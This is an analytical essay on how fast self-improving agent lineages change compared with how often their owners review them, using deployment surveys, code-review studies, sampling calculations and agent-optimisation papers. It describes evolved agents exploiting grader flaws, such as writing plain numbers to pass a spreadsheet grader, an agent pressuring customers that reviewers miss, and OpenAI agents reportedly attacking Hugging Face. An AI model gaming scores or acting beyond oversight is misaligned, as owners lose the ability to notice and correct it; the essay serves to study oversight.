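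That is only a rough guide to how long a generation takes. Training runs can overlap, so each model may have taken much longer to make, and the dates don't show whether Anthropic developed one from another. The steps between models may also be small. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi notes that the first of the three was only 1.5 points ahead of an earlier model, Mythos 5, on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. That is about a month of progress, although thezvi suspects the index understates the difference.

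METR's main finding is that scores on Anthropic's index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The faster rise could come from more frequent models, larger gains per model, or both, so neither figure shows that generations have become half as long.

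METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff told METR that AI mostly assists the company's researchers and seldom contributes fully autonomously. So people still take part in this layer's generations, whereas a skill can go through hundreds of generations without anyone present.

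If each layer kept up its pace for 30 days without a break, the turnover would be as follows (own calculation):

| Layer | Time per generation | Generations in 30 days | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and skills | 1 hour | 720 | The worked example |
| Harness code | 8.4 hours | 86 | Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench |
| Parameters of a large model | 5.5 weeks | 0.8 | Completion dates at Anthropic |

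A company can also reverse this order. At Keeta, the automated loop works on the model's parameters and staff revise the rest, so the parameters may well change more often than the skills.

Changes to the fast layers can outlast the model they evolved with. Zhang and colleagues took the agent their system had developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran it on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It solved 59.5% of the tasks, while the original agent solved 19.0% on the same model. With o3-mini, the scores were 33.0% and 23.0%. The shop therefore doesn't have to start again every time its supplier releases a model, but a new model also doesn't remove whatever the old lineage had built up, such as a refund procedure that discourages questions.

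### What keeps generations from getting shorter

Long tasks limit how many generations can run in a day, however many slots are available. If the shop's agent took on eight-hour jobs, such as reconciling a day's refunds with the bank, testing on complete jobs would allow at most three generations a day. A single slow run can also delay a generation, because if 49 runs finish within 10 minutes and one takes two hours, the optimiser must either wait or decide without that result.

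A time limit solves this, but it also affects which agents survive. In the Lean experiment, agents learned to repair failed proofs by reading the error messages and trying again. Some variants allowed ten or twelve attempts, but they scored poorly because long error histories led to cut-off replies and timeouts. Li and colleagues conclude that selection removed very large repair loops. An agent that needs 30 minutes for a correct proof fails a 20-minute test, so a limit that keeps generations short favours agents that finish quickly. In customer service, it could favour an agent that ends conversations early.

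Computing budgets are a limit too. In a rerun of Meta-Harness for *HERO* (2026), GPT-5 wrote three candidates per round, and the search stopped when it used up its allowance of test runs, after 4 to 11 rounds depending on the benchmark. Weng and colleagues used a cheaper model for the first two-thirds of their rounds because of their budget. With cheaper or faster models, the owner can either shorten generations or test more thoroughly.

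How long a test on live customers takes depends on how many customers there are. Suppose the shop has 5,000 conversations a day and wants to try each variant on 10,000. Ten variants would take 20 days (own calculation), and more computing power wouldn't shorten that.

The slowest tests are those that wait for an outcome. If the shop cares most about whether customers come back, and measures repeat orders within 30 days, a generation takes at least 30 days and at most 12 fit into a year. The shop could try 365 variants a year by starting a new one every day without waiting for the previous one's results. But each new variant could only build on results from variants at least 30 days old, so no line of descent could grow by more than about 12 generations in a year.

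The shop could avoid this wait by measuring something that arrives sooner, such as the rating a customer gives at the end of a chat. One-hour generations then become possible again, at least in simulation. But selection would now favour whatever raises ratings, and a generous voucher may do that without bringing the customer back. By the time the shop has its first 30-day figures on repeat orders, the lineage could be 720 generations further on.

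## How often do owners review, and how much do they see?

At one generation an hour, an owner would have to review the lineage 24 times a day to approve every generation. Few people will do that for a refund procedure. Software companies faced a similar problem when engineers began to finish changes faster than managers could approve them, and many companies automated release decisions. Their records give some idea of how owners of agent lineages are likely to behave.

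### Release without a manager

*Continuous deployment* means releasing software changes automatically, many times a day or week, once they pass automated checks. Suppose an engineer at the shop rewrites the code that looks up orders. The engineer first submits the rewrite as a *pull request*, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before anyone merges it into the shared code. A program builds the new version and runs a few thousand small tests, including one that checks whether an order with two parcels still shows both. If a test fails, the change goes back to the engineer.

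A change that passes goes first to a small share of customers, in a *staged release*. For example, 5% of conversations might use the new version for a day while a program compares its figures with the old version's. If the figures don't worsen by more than a set amount, the share rises to 25% and then to 100%. If they do, the program restores the old version within minutes, in an *automatic rollback*. A colleague may have read the pull request, but no manager has to approve the release.

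sysdesign-wiki, an online reference on system design, holds that quick recovery works better than trying to prevent every bad release with boards and freeze periods. That is plausible for faults that show up quickly. With 5,000 conversations a day, a 5% release covers 250 of them. If order lookups normally fail in 1% of conversations and the new version fails in 10%, the program counts about 25 failures where it expected two or three, and rolls back. If the new version fails in 1.5%, it counts about four, which could easily be chance (own calculation).

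The program also compares only the figures that somebody chose to collect. A variant that hands out needless vouchers would pass a staged release if nobody counted vouchers. A staged release is therefore one more automated test for an agent lineage, though one with the advantage of using real customers.

### How often companies release

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has surveyed software teams for over a decade. For DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), nearly 5,000 people answered questions in June and July 2025, including how often they deploy their main application or service:

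| Deployment frequency | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| On demand, several times a day | 16.2% |
| Between once an hour and once a day | 6.5% |
| Between once a day and once a week | 21.9% |
| Between once a week and once a month | 31.5% |
| Between once a month and once every six months | 20.3% |
| Less than once every six months | 3.6% |

About 23% deployed at least daily, while more than half deployed less than once a week. The fastest companies deploy far more often. In the report's foreword, software researcher Gene Kim writes that Amazon made 136,000 deployments a day in 2015.

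It is hard to say how quickly these figures are rising. DORA used to sort teams into tiers from low to elite, but the analyst firm RedMonk (2025) points out that the standard for each tier changed from year to year, so a team could change tier without changing its pace. CircleCI (2026), which sells tools for testing and releasing software, compared activity on its platform in September 2025 with the year before. The top 5% of teams went from 6.8 to 13.4 automated workflow runs a day, while the median team's daily runs rose 4%. A workflow run isn't always a release, but the gap suggests AI has sped up a minority of teams a lot and the typical team very little.

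Kim argues that when AI speeds up development, "our control systems—that's us—must also speed up". In a footnote, he adds that a control system must run at least twice as fast as whatever it controls. Taken literally, this would require at least two reviews per generation. Kim attributes the rule to the Nyquist stability criterion, but the factor of two comes from the sampling theorem, which concerns how often to measure a signal in order to reconstruct it. Neither result establishes how often a manager should read transcripts.

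Deployment frequency also doesn't measure how often changes are reviewed, since a team may deploy ten times a day with a colleague reading every change, or once a month with nobody reading any.

### Do approval boards catch bad changes?

At some companies, particularly banks, a *change advisory board* of people outside the team meets to approve or refuse each proposed change before release. This resembles an owner's veto over a finalist, so the boards' track record is relevant here.

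DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that approval by an outside board or a senior manager worsens software delivery performance. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, as quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *External approval ineffectiveness*, reports that teams that needed outside approval took longer to deliver changes, deployed less often and took longer to restore service after a failure. Their change fail rate, the share of deployments that need immediate repair, was no lower.

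Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* also reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found these boards largely ineffective as a control in the firms it supervises. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found no correlation between sending every change to a board and the rate of failed changes. But it also found that effective change management went with much better availability, so its criticism is of boards that give minor changes the same scrutiny as major ones.

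DORA's evidence comes from asking people how strongly they agree with statements such as "All significant changes must be approved by a senior manager prior to implementation" (from its *Survey Questions*). The researchers then relate the answers to the delivery performance that the same people report. Both the answers and the reported performance depend on memory and candour, and the sample leans towards technology companies. We also can't tell from a correlation whether boards make delivery worse or whether companies with fragile systems set up boards.

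The finding about speed is almost unavoidable, because a change that waits for a fortnightly meeting arrives later. The finding about failures is more interesting, but it covers only failures that need urgent repair. If a board stopped the shop's agent from discouraging questions, the benefit wouldn't show up in DORA's figures, because an agent that discourages questions doesn't break anything. The findings are therefore a good reason to doubt that a distant committee will spot faulty code, but they are little help in judging whether an owner can spot an unwanted trait.

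DORA (2019) recommends that a colleague review changes during development, with automation to catch problems early. This depends on colleagues having time to read them.

### What happened when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized company where time for review ran short. The company sells a customer-support platform to businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

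The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. For most estimates, He and colleagues used the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. These developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

AI's contribution to the rise is less certain, because developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, using co-workers whose AI use did not change in the same months to estimate what would have happened anyway. In their main estimate, adoption and continued use multiplied output by about 1.5. When they average the effect into a single step at adoption, it ranges from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and one method's estimate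 is not statistically significant. Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
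|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests that a person approved silently, without writing anything, stayed near 50%. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before.

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. If the shares and the volumes refer to the same two periods, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The number that people commented on grew by about two-thirds, which was too slow to keep up with the total (own calculations).

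Careful review also took longer. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a human comment took at least 63 hours from first edit to merging. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall figure recovered sooner because more changes bypassed careful review. Some of this was deliberate, since late in the period the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

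### What steady revert rates can tell us

The share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if thinner review had let through much more bad code. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is what one would expect if they were simply busier.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat too, although it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that never got merged rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have refused more of them, or authors may have abandoned more because AI had made them so easy to write.

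All this is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all the paper claims, but much weaker evidence that the missing scrutiny was unnecessary. An engineer reverts a change only after somebody notices a fault. Suppose 4 changes in 100 are faulty and people notice half of them, which leads to 2 reverts. If 8 are faulty and people notice only a quarter, there are still 2 reverts, but 6 unnoticed faults reach customers instead of 2 (own example).

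The total number of reverts can also rise while the rate stays steady. At the company's April 2026 level of AI use, He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer grew 1.4 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times.

The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, in which case little was lost, but we can't tell from the data. The problem is worse for an unscored trait, because it causes no error message and nobody would think to revert it.

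### Is this company typical?

One company with unlimited AI budgets and a public target is an extreme case, but research on public code also finds thin review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that publish AI code. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, much as before coding agents arrived. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few heavy users account for most of it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

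That pattern matters for lineages because an optimiser, which proposes changes around the clock, is the heaviest user of all. If review declines most for the contributors with the most automation, changes to the shop's refund procedure may well get too little of it.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The pattern was reversed for changes written without AI.

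When people do read AI-written code, they seem to read it with reasonable care. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but about 9% more human comments on AI-authored pull requests than on others by the same author in the same month. The main problem seems to be that fewer changes get a proper reading.

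AI companies also report that review is struggling to keep up with code output, though outsiders can't fully check their figures. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) said that code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year, that review had become a bottleneck, and that its customers reported many pull requests getting "skims rather than deep reads". The post advertises an automated reviewer, so Anthropic had a reason to emphasize the problem.

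In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* stated that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged in May, and again called human review a new bottleneck. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. An automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. According to Anthropic, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which had got past the company's earlier checks. In a September post, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, though the company's own models made that rating.

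### Approving single actions

Users of coding agents make a similar choice to owners, on a smaller scale. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval before each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Users can instead turn on automatic approval.

According to CFA UK's summary of data Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of the study, notes that part of the rise may come from people adjusting a cautious default to suit their preferences. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for users after about ten sessions, according to the wiki jc-aiwiki. Many experienced users, then, stop approving each step and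 watch for problems instead.

Watching an agent works only if someone is there to interrupt it, and nobody is when an optimiser runs overnight. The median stretch of uninterrupted work was about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* highlights a 93% approval rate when Claude Code asks for permission. That rate alone doesn't show that users are rubber-stamping requests, though people often take it as proof. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a careful user would approve 93% of them. Measuring attention would require knowing how often users approve requests they should refuse.

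These approvals are no more a review of the lineage than a support engineer's approval of a single reply.

### Interval, share and depth

Saying that an owner reviews an agent every week leaves out most of what determines whether they will find a problem. The *interval* is the time between two reviews, and it is the only quantity discussed here that is used in the turnover ratio. The *share* is the proportion of changes or conversations that the owner looks at. The *depth* is the chance that the owner recognises a fault in what they look at.

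How often owners review and how much they see can change separately. The company that He and colleagues studied had no fixed review interval. Each pull request was either reviewed or not, and the share reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The depth of review is harder to measure, but the fall in commented reviews suggests that it fell too.

Suppose a review with comments catches 60% of faults of a given kind and a silent approval catches 10%. Before the surge, when 39% of changes got comments and 50% got silent approval, people would have caught about 28% of these faults. By April 2026, when those shares were 21% and 47%, they would have caught about 17%. Because the number of changes also grew 3.1 times, the number of faults people missed would have grown about 3.6 times, even if each change was as good as before (own calculation with assumed catch rates, ignoring whatever automated reviewers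 catch).

A lineage is easier for its owner to review than a pile of pull requests because the finalist contains every surviving edit from earlier generations. A manager who reads only the finalist's refund procedure on Monday sees the combined result of the week's edits, but not the intermediate steps or the variants eliminated in testing. A procedure that looks harmless can still produce behaviour she wouldn't want, and she has to read conversations to find it.

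### How many transcripts are enough?

Suppose the agent pressures customers into accepting a voucher instead of a refund in 1% of its conversations, and the manager reads 50 transcripts chosen at random. Each transcript has a 99% chance of not showing the behaviour, so the chance that none of them shows it is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. She therefore has a 39.5% chance of seeing it.

In general, for a behaviour that occurs in a proportion p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n transcripts is

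1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of seeing the voucher behaviour, she needs 299 transcripts. A handy approximation is 3 divided by p, which gives 300. The numbers grow quickly for rarer behaviour (own calculation):

| Behaviour occurs in | Chance of seeing it in 50 transcripts | Transcripts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of conversations | 99.5% | 29 |
| 1% | 39.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 2,995 |
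| 0.01% | 0.5% | 29,956 |

At two minutes per transcript, reviewing 299 transcripts takes about ten hours, and reviewing 29,956 takes about 25 working weeks. Fifty transcripts are enough to learn what the agent usually does, but they are very unlikely to reveal something it does once in a thousand conversations.

The table also assumes perfect depth. If the manager recognises the pressure only half the time, because it is polite and the customer seems content, her chance of catching it in 50 transcripts drops to 22%, and she needs 598 transcripts for a 95% chance. One case may not be enough either, since she could reasonably take a single pushy reply for a fluke. For a 95% chance of seeing at least two, she needs 473 transcripts even with perfect depth (own calculations).

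An owner who reads 50 transcripts a week will have read 300 after six weeks, but they only count as a single sample if the agent stays the same. If the lineage acquires a behaviour in the fifth week, the first 200 transcripts contain no evidence of it.

### The delay before anyone notices

Even a review that works takes effect late. Suppose the voucher behaviour appears at a random moment and every later version inherits it. The manager reviews at a regular interval T, and each review has a chance q of revealing the behaviour. On average she waits half an interval for the next review, plus a full interval for every review that misses it:

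average delay = T × (1/q − ½).

If she reads 50 transcripts every Monday, q is 39.5% and the average delay is about 14 days. If she spreads them over the week, reading about seven a day, q falls to 6.8% but the average delay is still about 14 days (own calculation). For rare behaviour, the delay depends on how many transcripts she reads per week, and hardly at all on how often she reads.

The review interval matters when the behaviour is common. If the agent pressures 10% of customers, an owner who reviews weekly finds out after about 3.5 days on average, and one who reviews daily finds out after about 1.4. So reviewing more often without reading more helps an owner learn sooner about common behaviour, but not rare behaviour.

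Customers may report the problem first, but complaints will accumulate slowly if most customers never complain. At 5,000 conversations a day, the behaviour affects 50 customers daily. If one in 200 of them complains and the manager suspects a pattern after the third complaint, that takes about 12 days, during which the agent pressures about 600 people (own calculation with assumed rates). During a 5% staged release, three complaints would take about 240 days.

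Owners can take days to trace even a conspicuous event to their own agents. OpenAI found on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably carried out the attack of 11–13 July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the company's technical report on the incident.

DORA's figures for recovery after a failed deployment don't include such delays, because a deployment counts as failed only if it needs immediate intervention. A team can report that it restores service within an hour even if it ran a faulty version for a month before anybody noticed. A rollback then restores the old refund procedure in minutes, but someone still has to contact the customers who took a voucher when the shop owed them a refund.

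## How many generations of real selection fit between two reviews?

With 100 parallel slots, one generation of the shop's agent takes an hour. If the optimiser runs day and night, the turnover ratio G is as follows (own calculation):

| The owner reviews | Time between reviews | G |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the ten variants in a generation | 6 minutes | 0.1 |
| Once a day | 24 hours | 24 |
| Once a week | 168 hours | 168 |
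| Once a quarter (91 days) | 2,184 hours | 2,184 |

G stays below 1 when the owner approves every change, even if she is slow. If the ten approvals take her a whole day, the optimiser has to wait, so the generation also takes a day and G is still about 0.1. The shop then gets one generation a day instead of 24.

A slower test lowers G, just as more frequent reviews do. If the shop tests each batch of refund procedures on real customers for two weeks, a weekly review gives G = 0.5. The manager sees each generation twice, first halfway through the trial, when she can still stop a variant that is doing badly. Even an owner who reviewed once a quarter would have 6.5 generations to review instead of 2,184.

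G counts rounds of testing, and a round may change nothing or change the agent at random, so a high G doesn't by itself mean that approval has stopped shaping the lineage.

### Variants tested and changes inherited

With ten variants per generation, the shop tests 168 × 10 = 1,680 variants between two Mondays. In the shop's simple loop, at most one variant per generation becomes a parent, so the finalist can carry at most 168 accepted edits from that week. If a variant beats the parent in one generation out of four, and the loop keeps the old parent otherwise, the finalist carries 42 edits (own example).

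Some lineages produce their best version very early. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used four optimisers to evolve 16 agents on banking and command-line tasks. The version finally selected came from generation 1 in two runs and from generation 20 in two others. When the selected version comes from generation 1, the later generations cost money but contribute nothing to it.

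Conversely, a lineage can accept edit after edit without getting better. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) studied the common rule of keeping a change if the score went up. An optimiser revised the instructions for small language models solving school maths problems, and each revision was scored on the same 40 problems. When no real improvement was available, the rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. A check on fresh problems found that 72–100% of these changes had brought no improvement, and the smallest model ended up 4.9 points worse. The number of accepted edits therefore shows how much a lineage has changed, but not how much of that change was selection for better agents.

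### Can the test tell which variant is better?

Language models behave differently from one attempt to the next, so the same agent may handle a refund correctly once and get it wrong the next time. A variant can therefore win either because it is better or by chance.

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this matters across 1,030 evolution runs, using seven optimisation methods, six language models and four benchmarks. They repeated each method at least eight times per model and benchmark, and tested each resulting agent 8 or 16 times. They define the *resolution* of a test as the smallest true improvement it can reliably distinguish from noise. They hypothesise that optimisers already propose useful changes, and that evolution stalls because the tests can't identify them.

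To find out whether useful changes exist, they had a program write 100 skills for Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents solve on a computer's command line, and tried each skill 16 times on each of ten new tasks. The average success rate was 49.2%. Choosing the best skill for each task with hindsight would raise it to an estimated 61.8%, but some of that gain is luck. The same calculation gives 58.4% for 100 equally good skills, so real differences between the skills account for about 3.4 points.

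Zeng and colleagues also report a single skill that beat the average by 8.3 points across all ten tasks. This is weaker evidence, because the luckiest of 100 equally good skills could beat the average by up to about 10 points (own calculation).

Next they tested whether selection could find the better skills. They used another pool of 100 skills on 11 Terminal-Bench tasks and gave each selection rule the results of one or two attempts per skill. They used the remaining attempts to determine which skill was really better.

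| Selection rule | Picked the better of two skills |
|---|---|
| Higher score on one attempt | 49.7% |
| Rules built into SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, two attempts | 48.6% |
| Language models that read the record of one attempt | 45.4–49.0% |
| Coin flip | 50% |

GEPA is an optimiser that rewrites an agent's instructions after reading its attempts.

The 49.7% figure comes from a very hard test, because each choice concerned a single task. If one skill solves that task 58% of the time and the other 50%, comparing one attempt of each picks the better skill only 54% of the time (own calculation, with ties decided at random). No rule based only on those two results could do much better. The shop's test provides more evidence because it uses 50 conversations per variant.

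The evidence from complete runs is more relevant to the shop, because in those runs the optimiser scored each candidate on 18 tasks. Zeng and colleagues took the saved versions from SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA runs, with eight runs for each of two models, and retested them on the same tasks with eight attempts instead of one. Scores had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points during the runs, but in the retest the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points.

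The rise in scores came mostly from keeping lucky results. Suppose the shop's optimiser writes ten variants that, like their parent, all handle 80% of conversations correctly, and tests each on 50 conversations. The top scorer will on average appear about 9 points better than it is (own calculation). The optimiser then keeps that variant, and the dashboard shows an improvement even though the variant is no better than its parent.

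Independent runs also diverged. All started from the same skill, but by the last round the true quality of their agents had a standard deviation of about 2 to 5 points across runs, depending on the method and model. Zeng and colleagues compare this divergence to an unguided random walk.

The same noise affects a shop that chooses an optimiser from published results. In a survey of 171 results from nine papers, the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Reliably detecting a lead of that size on Terminal-Bench would take about 23 runs of each method. If four methods are run once each, the best one gets the top score only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for picking it by a random guess.

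### Large gains and scoring shortcuts

Some published gains are far too large to be noise. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest ones, on twelve benchmarks. For most of them, they looked for the one-sentence instruction in the evolved agent that could best explain the gain, and added only that to the original agent. Where the reported gain was above 3 points, this sentence alone recovered a median of 90% of it.

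Usually the sentence exploited a flaw in the scoring. On one spreadsheet benchmark, the grader didn't recalculate formulas, so it treated every cell with a formula as empty. An agent that wrote plain numbers instead gained about 30 points without getting better at spreadsheets. On a mathematics benchmark, some questions included the option that another answer was correct but a stronger result could be proved. This option appeared in 85 of 177 questions and was always the right answer.

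Zeng and colleagues found shortcuts on eight of the twelve benchmarks. When they fixed the scoring and retested the same agents, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

The spreadsheet benchmark also shows how selection depends on the size of an effect. Under the original grader, all eight runs of SkillOpt-Lite with one small model learned to write plain numbers. Under the repaired grader, this still raised scores by about 6 points, because the recalculation program couldn't evaluate some formulas. But 6 points is only two or three of the 39 tasks used for selection, and only two of the 12 agents evolved under the repaired grader kept the behaviour.

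Large gains can also be legitimate. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, two optimisers raised the scores of two models by 16 to 32 points, and Zeng and colleagues found no shortcut. The original agent kept only its last two steps in memory. One run changed just this setting and gained 29 points.

Every model's parameters stayed fixed in the study, so the results may not carry over to a system like Keeta's, which retrains its model. The data on choices between individual skills is limited to one model on Terminal-Bench, and the complete runs that Zeng and colleagues re-evaluated come from the same benchmark.

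### When selection works

Selection is easier when a test gives the same result each time, because a program can't score well through a lucky run. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether their hypothesis applies to programs that solve a task directly and receive a deterministic score. They note that these programs have improved steadily in areas such as code for graphics chips.

Testing each candidate more also helps. In another experiment with SkillOpt-Lite, Zeng and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per task for each candidate instead of using one. Over 16 runs, the mean final score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best agent's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. With one attempt, an ordinary candidate sometimes scored 80% by luck. Later candidates then had to beat a score that none of them could reach, and the run stalled within four rounds.

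A stricter rule for accepting changes can filter out much of the noise. ZayxShawn proposes testing each variant and its parent on the same problems and counting only the problems that exactly one of them solves. The loop accepts the variant once its wins outnumber its losses so heavily that a variant no better than its parent would get that far at most 5% of the time. When the experiment included one large improvement among many useless edits, this rule accepted only the improvement.

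The 5% applies to each variant, so testing one useless variant per hour for a week could still produce about eight false acceptances (own calculation). The rule also misses some small improvements. ZayxShawn, an independent researcher, tested it only on small models and changes to their instructions.

#### A judge that learned from known outcomes

If the shop doesn't have a reliable score for each conversation, a language model or another program has to judge the conversations. In *JET*, Teng, Cai and An (2026) studied how much the quality of this judge matters, using WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a request.

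Teng and colleagues first had an optimiser revise a judging program using clothing purchases whose true scores were known. They then froze the judge and let it guide the evolution of an agent that bought other goods, such as garden products and groceries. The optimiser never received the true scores for these purchases. Each condition had five runs of 40 rounds. The starting agents scored about 0.31 on average.

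| Who judged the candidates | Final true score | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The optimiser itself | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| A judge with a fixed rubric | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The evolved judge | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The evolved judge was better at giving partial credit. In one case, an agent bought a rug with the right colour and price but the wrong size, and the purchase had a true score of 0.83. The fixed-rubric judge gave it 0.32, while the evolved judge came within 0.001 of the true score.

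In this experiment, an owner could have done little to make up for a weak judge by choosing the finalist carefully. A perfect final choice among the candidates from the fixed-rubric runs would have closed about 9.7% of the gap to the evolved judge. The rest of the gap came from the candidates themselves, because the judge's scores and written feedback had influenced every rewrite.

These results don't contradict Zeng and colleagues. Each WebShop candidate attempted 500 tasks, and the agents had a lot of room to improve, so even a mediocre judge could recognise progress. The evolved judge's advantage is less certain than the overall gain, because each condition had only five runs and their results varied considerably. Both sets of purchases also used the same scoring rule, and a judge that learned from clothing sales might be much less useful if that rule changed.

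Teng and colleagues also ran a control in which the evolved judge could compute the true score exactly. The agent had to push a block onto a target, and it covered 77% of the target on average, compared with 62% with a fixed-rubric judge. Even with perfect selection, a lineage can't improve beyond the best variants the optimiser proposes.

#### Do gains add up over repeated rounds?

Improvements from one round also have to last through the next. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, 2026) let three optimisers improve an agent on 12 Terminal-Bench tasks, then added ten more tasks and let the optimisers continue.

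| Optimiser | 12 tasks, after round one | All 22 tasks, after round one | All 22 tasks, after round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

RELAI-VCL rejects any variant that fails at something the agent could already do. It was the only optimiser whose first-round changes helped on the wider set and whose second round improved the agent further. GEPA's instructions grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round, and some of the additions seemed to apply only to particular tasks.

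The paper's three authors work for the company behind RELAI-VCL. The differences are also small. Each agent attempted 22 tasks twice, for a total of 44 attempts. GEPA's apparent harm after round one amounts to one more failed attempt, and RELAI-VCL's second-round gain to two more successful ones (own calculation). It is sensible for a lineage to keep what already works, but this experiment is too small to establish that doing so makes gains compound.

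*Beneath the Surface* offers broader evidence, from eight evaluations of each of 16 final agents. Eleven were more reliable than their ancestors, and ten were more reliable on tasks the optimiser had never used. If each agent had an even chance of improving, ten or more of the 16 would improve about 23% of the time (own calculation, treating the lineages as independent). The result is more convincing for the two optimisers that rework the agent much as an engineer would, since seven of their eight agents improved on the unused tasks.

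All 16 agents also stopped solving some tasks that their ancestors had solved at least once in eight attempts. One lost ten such tasks while its average reliability rose by 5.2 points, so an owner can't tell from an average score which abilities a lineage has lost. Some of these losses are probably due to chance. If an agent solves a task one time in ten, it has only a 57% chance of solving it at all in eight attempts (own calculation), so even an unchanged agent would appear to lose a few abilities.

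### Correcting G for accuracy

A simple correction (own derivation) takes account of a test's mistakes. Suppose that in every generation the test chooses between two configurations whose true difference is always the same size. It picks the better one with probability q. Over G generations it makes Gq correct choices and G(1 − q) wrong ones. Each wrong choice cancels a correct one, which leaves

net correct choices = Gq − G(1 − q) = G(2q − 1).

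If 60% of choices are correct (q = 0.6), a week of 168 generations contains about 101 correct choices and 67 wrong ones. The lineage therefore moves about as far as it would in 34 generations with a perfect test. A quarter's 2,184 generations are equivalent to about 437 with a perfect test. At q = 0.5, the net movement is zero for any number of generations.

The correction is only a rough guide because real differences vary in size, and so does the accuracy with which a test detects them. For the shop's test of 50 conversations per variant, and a weaker variant that handles 80% of them correctly, the numbers are roughly as follows (own calculation, using a normal approximation):

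| True difference in score | Chance of picking the higher-scoring variant | Net correct choices in 168 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 0 |
| 1 point | 55% | 17 |
| 2 points | 60% | 34 |
| 5 points | 75% | 84 |
| 10 points | 92% | 141 |

More testing raises q but lowers G. If the shop uses 800 conversations per variant instead of 50, a generation takes 13.5 hours on its 100 slots, and G for a weekly review drops from 168 to about 12. For a two-point difference, q rises from 60% to about 85%. Correct choices minus wrong ones fall from 34 to about 9 a week, while wrong choices fall from 67 to 2 (own calculation).

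So with the same computing power, the quick, noisy loop may improve the score faster. But it also accepts many more edits that make the agent worse, and each edit can have side effects that the test doesn't measure.

### What a noisy test still favours

When the test can't tell variants apart, the lineage still changes. Over 168 coin flips, the numbers of correct and wrong choices typically differ by about 13 (own calculation). Two shops that start with the same agent could therefore have noticeably different agents a week later, though neither shop's test selected for the difference. Biologists call such random change *drift*. Traits that don't affect the score can drift even if the test is accurate.

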